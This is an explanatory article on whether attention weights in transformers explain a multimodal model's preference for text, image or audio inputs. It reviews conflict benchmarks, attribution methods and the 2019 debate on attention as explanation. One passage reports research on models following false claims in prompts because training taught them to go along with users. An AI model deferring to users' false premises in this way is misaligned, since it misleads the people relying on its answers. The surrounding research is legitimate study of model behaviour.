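# Whether attention weights explain a transformer's preference for one input source or modality

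## Attention weights, preferences and three meanings of "explain"

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of inputs by repeatedly passing information between positions in the sequence. Most current language models are transformers, and many take in images, video or sound as well as text. The information passes through an operation called attention, which gives each position a weighted average of information from the positions in the sequence, using weights between 0 and 1. Researchers can easily read these weights from a running model, and they often treat them as an explanation of its output.

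Suppose a user shows a multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images or other data) a picture of a blue strawberry, adds the sentence "The strawberry is red" and asks what colour it is. The model answers "blue" when given only the picture and "red" when given only the sentence. If it follows the sentence in most cases of this kind when given both, it has a preference for text. A preference here is a tendency to answer according to one source when two sources disagree and the model can use each alone. Establishing a preference takes some care, since a model that cannot make out the colour in the picture would also answer "red". Suppose someone then extracts the attention weights, finds that the sentence received far more weight than the picture, and concludes that this is why the model answered as it did.

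Researchers have tested models on pictures of blue strawberries and other everyday objects in the wrong colour. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced these pictures, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used 469 of them to ask five models for either the object's colour in the picture or its usual colour. Asked for the usual colour, the models gave it in only 17.7 to 55.7 percent of cases and tended to name the colour in the picture instead. In these experiments the picture contradicts knowledge stored in the model, and the prompt contains no false sentence. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) is closer to the case above because it paired pictures with captions that contradict them. The two kinds of conflict may involve different mechanisms.

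### How a picture becomes tokens

A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector, a list of numbers. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model looks up its starting vector, the embedding, in a table. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer can also classify images well if it receives each image as a sequence of small square patches, like the words of a sentence.

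Multimodal models build on this with three parts: an encoder that turns the patches into vectors, a connector that converts those vectors into the language model's format, and the language model itself. LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has a simple design in which the connector is a single trainable matrix. Its output vectors have the same length as word embeddings. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), one image in the later version LLaVA-1.5 yields 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the connector expands each vector to 5,120 numbers before they join the vectors of the question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a review of the field, treats this design as the minimal template for such models. Qwen2.5-VL, a widely studied model from Alibaba, follows the same plan, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that its patch vectors enter the context like the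 embedding of any other token.

The language model therefore receives the picture and the sentence as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for vision. The strawberry picture is a block of several hundred tokens, the sentence is only a handful, and the model divides its attention among all of them.

### What an attention weight is

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and with it the form of attention that most models still use. The unit that computes it is the attention head. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every token. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token (multiply entry by entry, then add up). This gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of $d$, the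 length of the keys, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and large scores make training difficult. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the values in proportion to these weights. With all queries, keys and values packed into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Softmax raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. In a toy head with $d = 4$ and three tokens (a picture token, the word "red" and the word "is"), the dot products with the query of the answering position might be 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and their sum is 11.11, so the weights are 0.67 for the picture token, 0.24 for "red" and 0.09 for "is".

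For each position that a head updates, its weights sum to 1 over the tokens available to it, so one token's weight can fall just because another's rose. If the dot product for "red" rises from 2 to 4, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The picture's weight drops by almost a third, although the picture, its key and its value haven't changed. The weights also sum to 1 when no token holds anything useful for the head.

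Language models that generate text also restrict each position to drawing on itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Experimenters can cut off a source in the same way. In the toy head, cutting off the picture token raises the weight of "red" from 0.24 to 0.73, so the experiment removes the picture and also gives the sentence more weight.

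Because an image can have hundreds of tokens, researchers mostly work with totals. The attention mass of a source is the sum of the weights on all its tokens, and attention per token is that mass divided by the number of tokens. The two measures can rank sources differently. If 20 text tokens and 576 image tokens each receive half of the attention, the masses are equal, but the average text token gets 28.8 times as much as the average image token. *When Language Overrules* (2025) defines its Modality Dominance Index as this per-token ratio and counts any value above 1 as text dominance. Because the index measures only attention, a model could score 28.8 and still answer "blue".

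Attention weights sum to 1 in softmax attention, which some recent models use in only some of their layers. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announced a multimodal model that combines softmax attention with linear attention, a variant that omits the softmax and needs less compute. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, the model has roughly three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, so about a quarter of its layers have softmax weights.

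### Heads, layers and the running sum

Each attention head produces its own set of weights, and a model has many heads. The original transformer had eight heads in each layer and six layers in each of its two halves. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Anyone who reports a single figure for a model's attention to a picture therefore has to choose which heads, layers and positions to select or average over.

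*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these parts, and most later work on the insides of transformers relies on its description. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs are added together. After the last layer, the model converts the running vector at the final position into a score for every word in its vocabulary, including "red" and "blue".

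In this description the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the running vector of token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the learned matrices that determine what the head extracts from a token and how it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of tokens to draw on is separable from the information that moves. The weights $A$ contain only the former. A token's contribution is its whole term in the sum, so a large weight on a small vector may add next to nothing.

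Feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), sit between the attention steps. They transform each token's running vector separately and move no information between tokens. In a LLaVA-type model, information from the picture can therefore reach the final position only through attention, but it may get there indirectly. If the picture comes before the question, the word "strawberry" in the question may take up the colour in an early layer. A later head that puts its weight on that word then passes on information from the picture, but a count of attention by modality would classify that weight as attention to text.

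A model can also draw on knowledge stored in its parameters, such as the fact that strawberries are usually red. Research on language models suggests that such facts are stored mainly in the MLPs. Because this source has no tokens, it can decide an answer without receiving any attention weight, and comparing attention to the picture with attention to the prompt leaves it out.

In some newer designs, the number of image tokens is also a poor guide to how much of the image has entered the model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that compresses each block of 2 × 2 patch vectors into one token. The model also uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes image features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the running vectors in the first three layers of the language model. This addition bypasses attention, so the same image token carries more information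 in the fourth layer than it did at the start. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three versions of the technique. In the original version, the later additions bring in four times as many image vectors as the first entry does when the image is square.

### Three claims in one word

Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they printed attention patterns that seemed to follow the grammar of sentences. But the statement that attention explains a preference can mean three things. The first is that attention predicts the preference, so one can tell from the weights which source the model will follow. The second is that attention produces the preference, so changing the weights changes the answer. The third is that attention reveals why training gave the model this preference. Related terms also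 vary in meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word "mechanistic" in research on model internals. The narrowest requires a causal claim, while a broader one covers any look inside a model.

Prediction is the easiest meaning to test. Researchers can record weights and answers over many conflicts and check whether they can predict the answers from the weights, preferably on new examples. Lietzow and colleagues picked out the small group of heads with the most influence on whether a model names the colour in the picture or the usual colour. They then added up the weight that these heads give to all image tokens, or the image share, using only examples in which the answer changed with the question. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the image share was higher by 0.19 to 0.24 on average when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, a model family from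 Google, it stayed between 0.5 and 0.9 for both questions, with a mean difference near zero, so the image share of these heads does not even predict PaliGemma's answer.

Where the attention share does move with the answer, the reason is still unknown. The change in the question's wording may have shifted each of them separately. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that evidence from a lower rung of Judea Pearl's causal ladder is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung covers questions about association, the next covers questions about intervention, and the highest covers questions about what would have happened in a particular instance.

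To show that attention produces a preference, one has to alter the weights during a run, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Many experiments on attention heads instead alter a head's output, which depends on both its weights and its values. Lietzow and colleagues set the whole output of their selected heads to zero, which overturned 68 to 96 percent of the answers based on stored knowledge and at most 7.5 percent of those based on the picture. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* multiplied the outputs of single heads by factors between −10 and 10. Such interventions can show that a head matters, but not whether its weights are the reason. The distinction matters for the smaller PaliGemma model, where the image share moved by only 0.05 but removing the heads overturned 95.9 percent of the knowledge-based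 answers, the highest figure of the five models.

Even a clean intervention on the attention weights supports only the claim that this change alters answers under the conditions tested. It does not rule out that another part of the model could produce the same preference. Such results are also usually averages over many prompts, whereas a user who asks why the model has just answered "red" wants to know about one run. Joshi and colleagues place questions about a single run on the highest rung. Rerunning the model on the same prompt with different attention weights helps, but each rerun answers the question only for the change made.

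A model's preference arises during training, so explaining its origin requires looking beyond the finished model. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the researcher Naomi Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, and argues that most research answers only the first question. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond almost exclusively to one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these seemingly indispensable neurons from forming during training, performance improved. In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, she listed attention patterns that mirror syntax among the findings that invite similar assumptions about which features are necessary, and recommended repeating any analysis on versions of the model saved during training. She added that observing training cannot establish causal claims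 without interventions.

The model's preference for the sentence in the strawberry example could have arisen in at least two ways. The language model inside Qwen3-VL learned from text before it processed any images, and the first stage of multimodal training, on about 67 billion tokens, adjusted only the connector, so the preference might be left over from that order of training. Alternatively, the captions in the training data may have been mostly correct, so that following the text rarely led to an error. The finished model's attention weights could be identical in both cases. To distinguish them, one would have to train models that differ only in the order of training or only in the reliability of the captions, and see which difference changes the preference.

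## Measuring preference with conflicting inputs

Before asking whether attention explains a preference, experimenters have to show that the preference exists. They can do this without examining the model's internals, but they have to rule out other reasons for the model's answers.

### The MC² benchmark

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, built the benchmark MC² to measure which modality a model prefers. It has 2,000 items in eight tasks, such as counting, naming colours and recognising sports. Each item combines a photograph, a text of about 40 words and a question on which the two disagree. In one item, the photograph shows zebras, the text describes two wildebeests in a dry savanna, and the question is which animal is shown. The photographs and questions come from an existing dataset. The language models GPT-4o-mini and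 DeepSeek-V3 wrote the conflicting texts from the photographs' captions, so that each text fits the scene except on the point in question. The team then used comparatively weak multimodal models to select items that a model can answer from either source alone, and three people checked each item.

This selection is meant to ensure that a model that follows the text could also have used the photograph. In the team's check, every model averaged more than 95 percent correct over the eight tasks when given only one of the two sources.

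In the main test the model receives both sources and chooses between two answers, one supported by each. Because models sometimes favour an option for its position, the team asks every question twice with the options swapped and discards the item if the model changes its answer. $S_{\text{vision}}$ is the percentage of all items on which the model consistently follows the photograph, and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the percentage on which it consistently follows the text. The Vision Ratio is

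$$\frac{S_{\text{vision}}}{S_{\text{vision}} + S_{\text{text}}}$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the photograph on 11.9 percent of items and the text on 77.2 percent. The Vision Ratio excludes the other 10.9 percent of items, so the model's ratio is 11.9 / 89.1, or 13.4 percent. A ratio above 50 percent counts as a preference for vision.

| Model | Follows photograph (%) | Follows text (%) | Vision Ratio (%) |
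|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.9 | 77.2 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.3 | 78.3 | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.9 | 58.6 | 26.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 34.0 | 48.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.2 | 35.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.4 | 20.0 | 78.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 69.5 | 15.8 | 81.5 |

Of the 20 open models tested, 14 favoured the text. The six exceptions all belong to the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families, although the smallest InternVL3 model tested also favoured text. Larger models had higher ratios in every family with several sizes. The increase was less than 2 points between the two LLaVA-1.5 models but 40 points between the smallest and largest InternVL3 models. The preference for text in most models agrees with *Words or Vision* (2025), which found that models often follow a text even when it is wrong, and that open models do so more than proprietary ones.

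The ratios behind these averages vary widely by task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a ratio of 84 percent on questions about sports and 21 percent on questions about the mood of people in the picture. GPT-4o-mini, the only proprietary model tested, ranges from 97 percent on sports to 25 percent on counting. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest that an uneven distribution of attention contributes to such preferences. If so, the distribution would have to change with the task, because a fixed preference for one modality cannot produce both high and low ratios in the same model.

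### Text, image and sound together

Models that also accept sound seem to behave differently. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these omni-modal models on 1,000 items with conflicting text, image and audio. Each item combines a picture, a recording and a short sentence, such as "the bird is squawking". The three come from different categories, out of six that include animals, vehicles and musical instruments. The model chooses which of three labels best describes the item's main subject. Random choice would select each modality a third of the time.

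Eight of the ten models chose the image's label in more than half of the items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72 percent and the text in only 7 percent. The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, each chose the text in 52 percent. But when Yan and colleagues removed the audio, so that only the text and image conflicted, all ten models favoured the image. Qwen3-Omni's preference between text and images therefore depends on whether audio is also present.

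Yan and colleagues conclude that most omni-modal models no longer show the text preference of earlier models. The difference from earlier results might be partly due to the task. Yan and colleagues pair inputs such as a picture of a dog and a sentence about a train, which do not contradict each other on any fact, so the model has to judge which is the main subject. In MC², both sources describe the same scene and disagree about one detail. The texts also differ in length, with a single short sentence in Yan and colleagues' task and about 40 words in MC². Yan and colleagues do not describe checking whether each model can identify each source by itself. All ten models chose the audio in fewer than 21 percent of the three-way items, and Ming-Lite-Omni chose it in 1 percent, but failing to recognise the sounds could also produce these low rates.

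The team also trained small classifiers to predict, from the running vector at the last position, which modality the model would choose. Their accuracy was close to chance in the first 30 percent of layers, then rose sharply between 40 and 70 percent of the model's depth, reaching about 90 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The choice can therefore be predicted from the vector at that depth without using attention weights, but the classifiers do not identify what produced it.

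### Relative uncertainty and the balance point

A model may answer correctly from either source alone and still be much more certain of one of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, argue that a ratio over a whole dataset mixes this difference in certainty with the model's own preference. To separate the two, they generated pictures and texts at graded levels of difficulty. The easiest picture contains a single coloured shape, and the hardest contains a small shape among 70 others, many of which overlap it. The easiest text states a conflicting colour outright. A harder one says that the square has the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings, so the model must first recall that these are blue.

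They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answer. If $p(y)$ is the probability of each possible answer token $y$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

which is close to zero when one answer has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. One run with the text alone gives $H_t$, and another with the picture alone gives $H_v$. The relative uncertainty is

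$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

If $H_t$ is 0.25 and $H_v$ is 0.75, the value is −1, which means the model is more certain of the text. A positive value means it is more certain of the picture.

In all six models tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this value rose. The models differed in the point where the curve crosses 50 percent, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the balance point. A model with a balance point of −0.5 leans towards vision, because it follows each source equally often only when the text is clearly easier. The Qwen models had negative balance points, while those of the LLaVA models were near or above zero.

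This separation can reverse a ranking of models. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often than Qwen2.5-VL on this dataset, mainly because the picture was more often the easier input for it, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues. But Qwen2.5-VL has the more negative balance point and continues to follow the picture when the text is considerably easier. Anyone comparing attention in these two models would first have to decide which difference to explain.

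The balance point is less stable than its description as an "inherent" preference suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on other data, including four tasks from MC². The downward slope appeared every time, but the balance point varied considerably between datasets. They interpret this as a preference towards particular types of data. The formula also discards the overall level of uncertainty. Entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give −1, as do 0.25 and 0.75, although uncertainty is close to zero for both sources in the first case.

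In one example, the team made the text harder but left the picture unchanged, and the model switched from the text's answer to the picture's. They also decoded a provisional answer from each layer and counted how often it switched between the two sources. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the answer switched an average of 1.43 times near the balance point and 0.71 times away from it. Close conflicts therefore take longer to settle inside the model, and a measurement from one layer may show a preference that later layers reverse.

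### Removing a source instead of contradicting it

A simpler test removes one modality and measures how far accuracy falls. This shows whether the model needs that modality for the task, but not which source it would follow if the two disagreed. If the sentence correctly says that the strawberry is blue, removing the picture may not lower accuracy, since the sentence supplies the same information. The same model might still follow the picture when the sentence says "red". A model that needs both sources to answer may also follow either one when they conflict.

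*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives an example from visual question answering. LXMERT, an early multimodal model, answered 72.5 percent of questions correctly with both inputs, 31 percent without the image and 8 percent without the text. Accuracy fell further without the text because the text is the question. Without it the model cannot know what to answer, whereas without the image, "How many" still shows that the answer is a number. The two lower accuracies therefore reflect the task more than the model. Accuracy also fails to measure an input's importance when the model has to judge whether a caption matches a picture. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat beside a photograph of a dog will probably reject it without the photograph too, so the measured importance of vision is zero even if the model compared the two.

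Parcalabescu and Frank instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. A player's Shapley value is its average effect on the result when it joins the others, over all orders in which the players could join. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) treats each modality as one player. For a picture $P$ and a text $T$, the picture's value is then

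$$\varphi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(P) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(P,T) - v(T)\right]$$

where $v$ is the model's output with the listed inputs. Take $v$ to be the probability of answering "red" in the strawberry example, with made-up figures of 0.5 for the question alone, 0.1 with the picture, 0.9 with the sentence and 0.8 with both. The picture's value is half of −0.4 plus half of −0.1, or −0.25. The sentence's value is 0.55 by the same calculation. Together they make 0.30, exactly the rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

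MM-SHAP applies the idea to individual tokens. It hides random subsets of words and image patches, estimates a value for each token from the changes in the output, and adds up the absolute values within each modality. The text's share of the total is the textual degree. With the two values above, the sentence would get 0.55 / 0.80, or 69 percent, and the picture 31 percent, even though the picture worked against the answer. A model that did this on every item would always choose "red" and have a Vision Ratio of zero. The scores differ because MM-SHAP measures how much each source moves the output in either direction, while the Vision Ratio counts which source the answer follows.

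On a benchmark of captions with small errors, the textual degree averaged 41.9 percent for LXMERT, 50.7 percent for CLIP and between 56 and 62 percent for four versions of ALBEF, so the models did not all rely on the same modality. LXMERT's score also rose from 35.5 percent on matching captions to 62.8 percent on captions that did not fit the picture at all, which shows that the score depends heavily on the input as well as the model. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the analysis to models that generate text and found that text contributed more than images in every model and task. Images contributed more when the models explained an answer than when they gave it.

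Shapley scores do not depend on whether the answer is correct, as *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) also stresses when it applies them to speech recognition from sound and video. They can therefore be used where accuracy is low. But computing them requires running the model on inputs with many parts hidden, and its response to a half-blank picture may not reflect how it uses a complete one.

### Wording and competence

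Even when the conflict between inputs is well built, a model's apparent preference may reflect a prompt that states or implies which source to follow. On MC² with a neutral prompt, InternVL3-14B has a Vision Ratio of 55.0 percent. An instruction to answer from the image raised it to 95 percent, and an instruction to answer from the text lowered it to 31 percent. LLaVA-1.6-7B hardly responded to instructions. When told to use the image, it still followed the text on 70.9 percent of items and the image on only 16.0 percent. A neutral prompt is also a choice of wording, so InternVL3-14B's ratio under that prompt is a poor guide to its ratio under others.

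A model may also follow a false sentence in a prompt because training has taught it to go along with what users say. In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish this compliance from the influence of stored knowledge. Their benchmark has 4,026 items at three levels. The first pairs an unusual image with a neutral question, so only stored knowledge conflicts with the image. The second pairs an ordinary image with a prompt that makes a false claim about it. The third pairs an unusual image with a prompt that asserts what is usually true.

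The first and third levels both use unusual images, so comparing them shows the effect of the added claim. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 62.3 to 50.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 and from 66.2 to 55.0 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.1 stayed at about 77 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.1 to 95.4 percent. The second level is harder to compare with the others because the models' stored knowledge supports the image. This may be why GPT-5.1 had its highest accuracy there, at 83.1 percent.

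Wang and colleagues also propose a Visual Robustness Score that distinguishes errors in the direction of the text from other errors. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy $A$ and resistance $R$, the share of items on which the model avoids the answer suggested by the text or by stored knowledge:

$$\frac{2AR}{A + R}$$

If a model answers 60 percent of items correctly and gives the misleading answer on 30 percent, $R$ is 0.7 and the score is 0.65. If all its errors were the misleading answer, $R$ would equal $A$ and the score would be 0.60, the same as its accuracy.

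Accuracy also depends on the question format. At the second level, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 74.2 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly but only 40.4 percent of open-ended ones. In the open-ended version, the model has to explain the scene under the false premise, so some of these errors may come from following the request.

Unequal competence is harder to remove. The 95 percent threshold in MC² applies to the average over tasks, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B counted objects correctly from the photograph alone in only 84.4 percent of cases. When the text and photograph conflicted on a count, it followed the text in 86.4 percent of items and the photograph in 2.4 percent. If the check used two-option questions and the model guessed whenever it could not count, it may have been unable to count the objects in up to 31 percent of the photographs. Even then, in at least 55 percent of all counting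 items, it could count from the photograph but followed the text. Weak counting can therefore exaggerate the preference for text but cannot explain all of it.

The problem is more likely to affect comparisons between models. Across ten models, Zhang, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.964 between the Vision Ratio and average accuracy on standard visual benchmarks, which they take as a sign that the ratio is a useful indicator of visual ability. But the correlation also means that the models with high ratios are mostly those that perform better on visual tasks. A model with less uncertainty about what a picture shows will follow the picture more often, even if its leaning is the same. Comparing leanings would require matching the models on relative uncertainty for each item, which the Vision Ratio does not do.

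## Experiments that change attention weights in text classifiers

Once behavioural tests have established a preference, one can ask whether attention weights explain it. In 2019, researchers debated the more general question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using small text classifiers. A typical classifier used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and a linear classifier made a prediction from the weighted sum. Because the model had only one set of attention weights per text, experimenters could replace them all at once and see whether the prediction changed.

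### Correlations and alternative weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) assumed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They ran tests on classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length ranged from 8 tokens in a simple question-answering task to about 2,000 in hospital discharge summaries.

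They compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input while attention stays fixed. A leave-one-out score is the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two agreed on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half for random rankings. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it averaged only about 0.1. Average τ between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

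Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise. But the two measures generally agreed with each other much better than with attention, which noise alone would not explain. Agreement between attention and gradients also rose, to about 0.65 on IMDb, when a layer that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM. An LSTM's hidden state for one word can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on that state may apply to more than that word.

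To test the other premise, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. One review in their data includes the phrase "what a waste of time", and the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with much of the attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01.

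The search measured the difference between two sets of weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\sum_i \alpha_i\log\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i \beta_i\log\frac{\beta_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$$

The divergence is zero for identical weights. If the two sets put their weight on entirely different words, $m_i$ is half of whichever weight is not zero, so every logarithm equals $\log 2$ and the divergence reaches its maximum of 0.69. The search came close to this maximum for many texts. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words indicate the diagnosis very reliably.

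Jain and Wallace concluded that one cannot say a classifier made a prediction because it attended to particular words. They also conceded that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

### Removing the most attended items

Attention weights apply to hidden states, but the gradients and leave-one-out scores they were compared with apply to words. Serrano and Smith (2019) avoided this mismatch in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, an independent study, by testing only whether the weights rank the attention layer's inputs by importance. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some models applied attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, and the tests changed only the final level.

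In the two-level models with recurrent encoders, removing the sentence with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random sentence. But neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 percent of texts across the four datasets, even though the average text length in each dataset was only 4 to 16 sentences. A sentence can still have contributed to the prediction if removing it leaves the class unchanged. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to classify it.

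Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another, starting with the largest attention weight, until the class changed. If another order changes the class with fewer removals, the attention order has not found the smallest set of items the decision depends on. The attention order often needed fewer removals than a random order. It needed more than a gradient order, which ranks items by how strongly the classifier's confidence in its decision responds to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

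The amount of mixing again made a large difference. With recurrent encoders, the predicted class often stayed the same until most of the items had been removed. Predictions changed much earlier in models whose encoder combines only neighbouring words, and earlier still in models without an encoder. In models without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and too unreliable to justify an individual decision, which is a milder claim than the title of *Attention is not Explanation*.

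### Weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights on two grounds. First, the attention layer computes the weights, and training adjusts that layer together with the rest of the model, so choosing new weights separately for each text does not produce a model that would compute them. Second, attention may provide one explanation among several, so finding another does not make the original false. A two-class model reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to a single number, and many different weightings can give the same number.

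The objection about uniqueness depends on whether an explanation should be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, or faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. Several plausible explanations can coexist. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different weights for the same prediction would be a problem for faithful explanations if a trained model really produces them.

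They tested this in several ways, using only two-class tasks. In one test, they trained the LSTM classifier with equal weights for all words from the start. On the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by less than 0.01. They set these datasets aside because the classifier hardly needs attention there, so its insensitivity to the weights is unsurprising. In another test, they trained the ordinary model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed considerably between runs, which makes the differences found by the earlier search less remarkable.

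They also trained complete adversarial models. If $b$ is the original model and $a$ the adversary, training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The left term measures the difference between their predictions, and the right term measures the difference between their weights. The adversary therefore has to match the original's predictions with different weights, using one set of parameters for all texts. The constant $\lambda$ determines how much the difference in weights counts.

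On IMDb, an adversary reached an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and still had an F1 score of 0.905. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from about 0.78 to 0.69 at a divergence of 0.646. Very different weights can therefore accompany the same predictions, despite the objection, but how far this holds depends on the task, and the search on single texts exaggerated it.

In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this classifier too.

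| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, weights from LSTM | Simple classifier, weights from adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

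The LSTM's weights improved the simple classifier on every task, by more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights worked much worse, except on anemia. Ordinary attention weights therefore contain real information about which words matter for a task. This doesn't show that the LSTM's own prediction came from those words, because weights can be useful to a second model however the first model used them. The IMDb adversary, for instance, classified the reviews well even though it gave high weights to words that were of little use by themselves, so its hidden states had probably carried the evidence to other positions before attention was applied.

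### Why predictions survive new weights

The tolerance of these classifiers has a simple mathematical source, which Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out. Because the classifier is linear and the weights sum to 1, its score can be rewritten as

$$W\sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(W h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state of word $i$. The expression in brackets is the score that the classifier would give to that hidden state alone, so the final score is an average of the single-word scores. Suppose three words have scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.00, and moving the large weight to the last word gives 1.93. If the scores are 4.0, 0 and −0.5 instead, the same move reduces the result from 3.15 to 0.

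In the ordinary LSTM, single hidden states already gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89 on news articles, so most choices of weights led to the same answer. Tutek and Šnajder then added a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the vector of its own word, and the average fell to 0.62. Shuffling the weights now reduced the F1 score by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while performance with the learned weights dropped by only about 1 point. Whether different weights lead to different predictions thus depends partly on how the model is trained.

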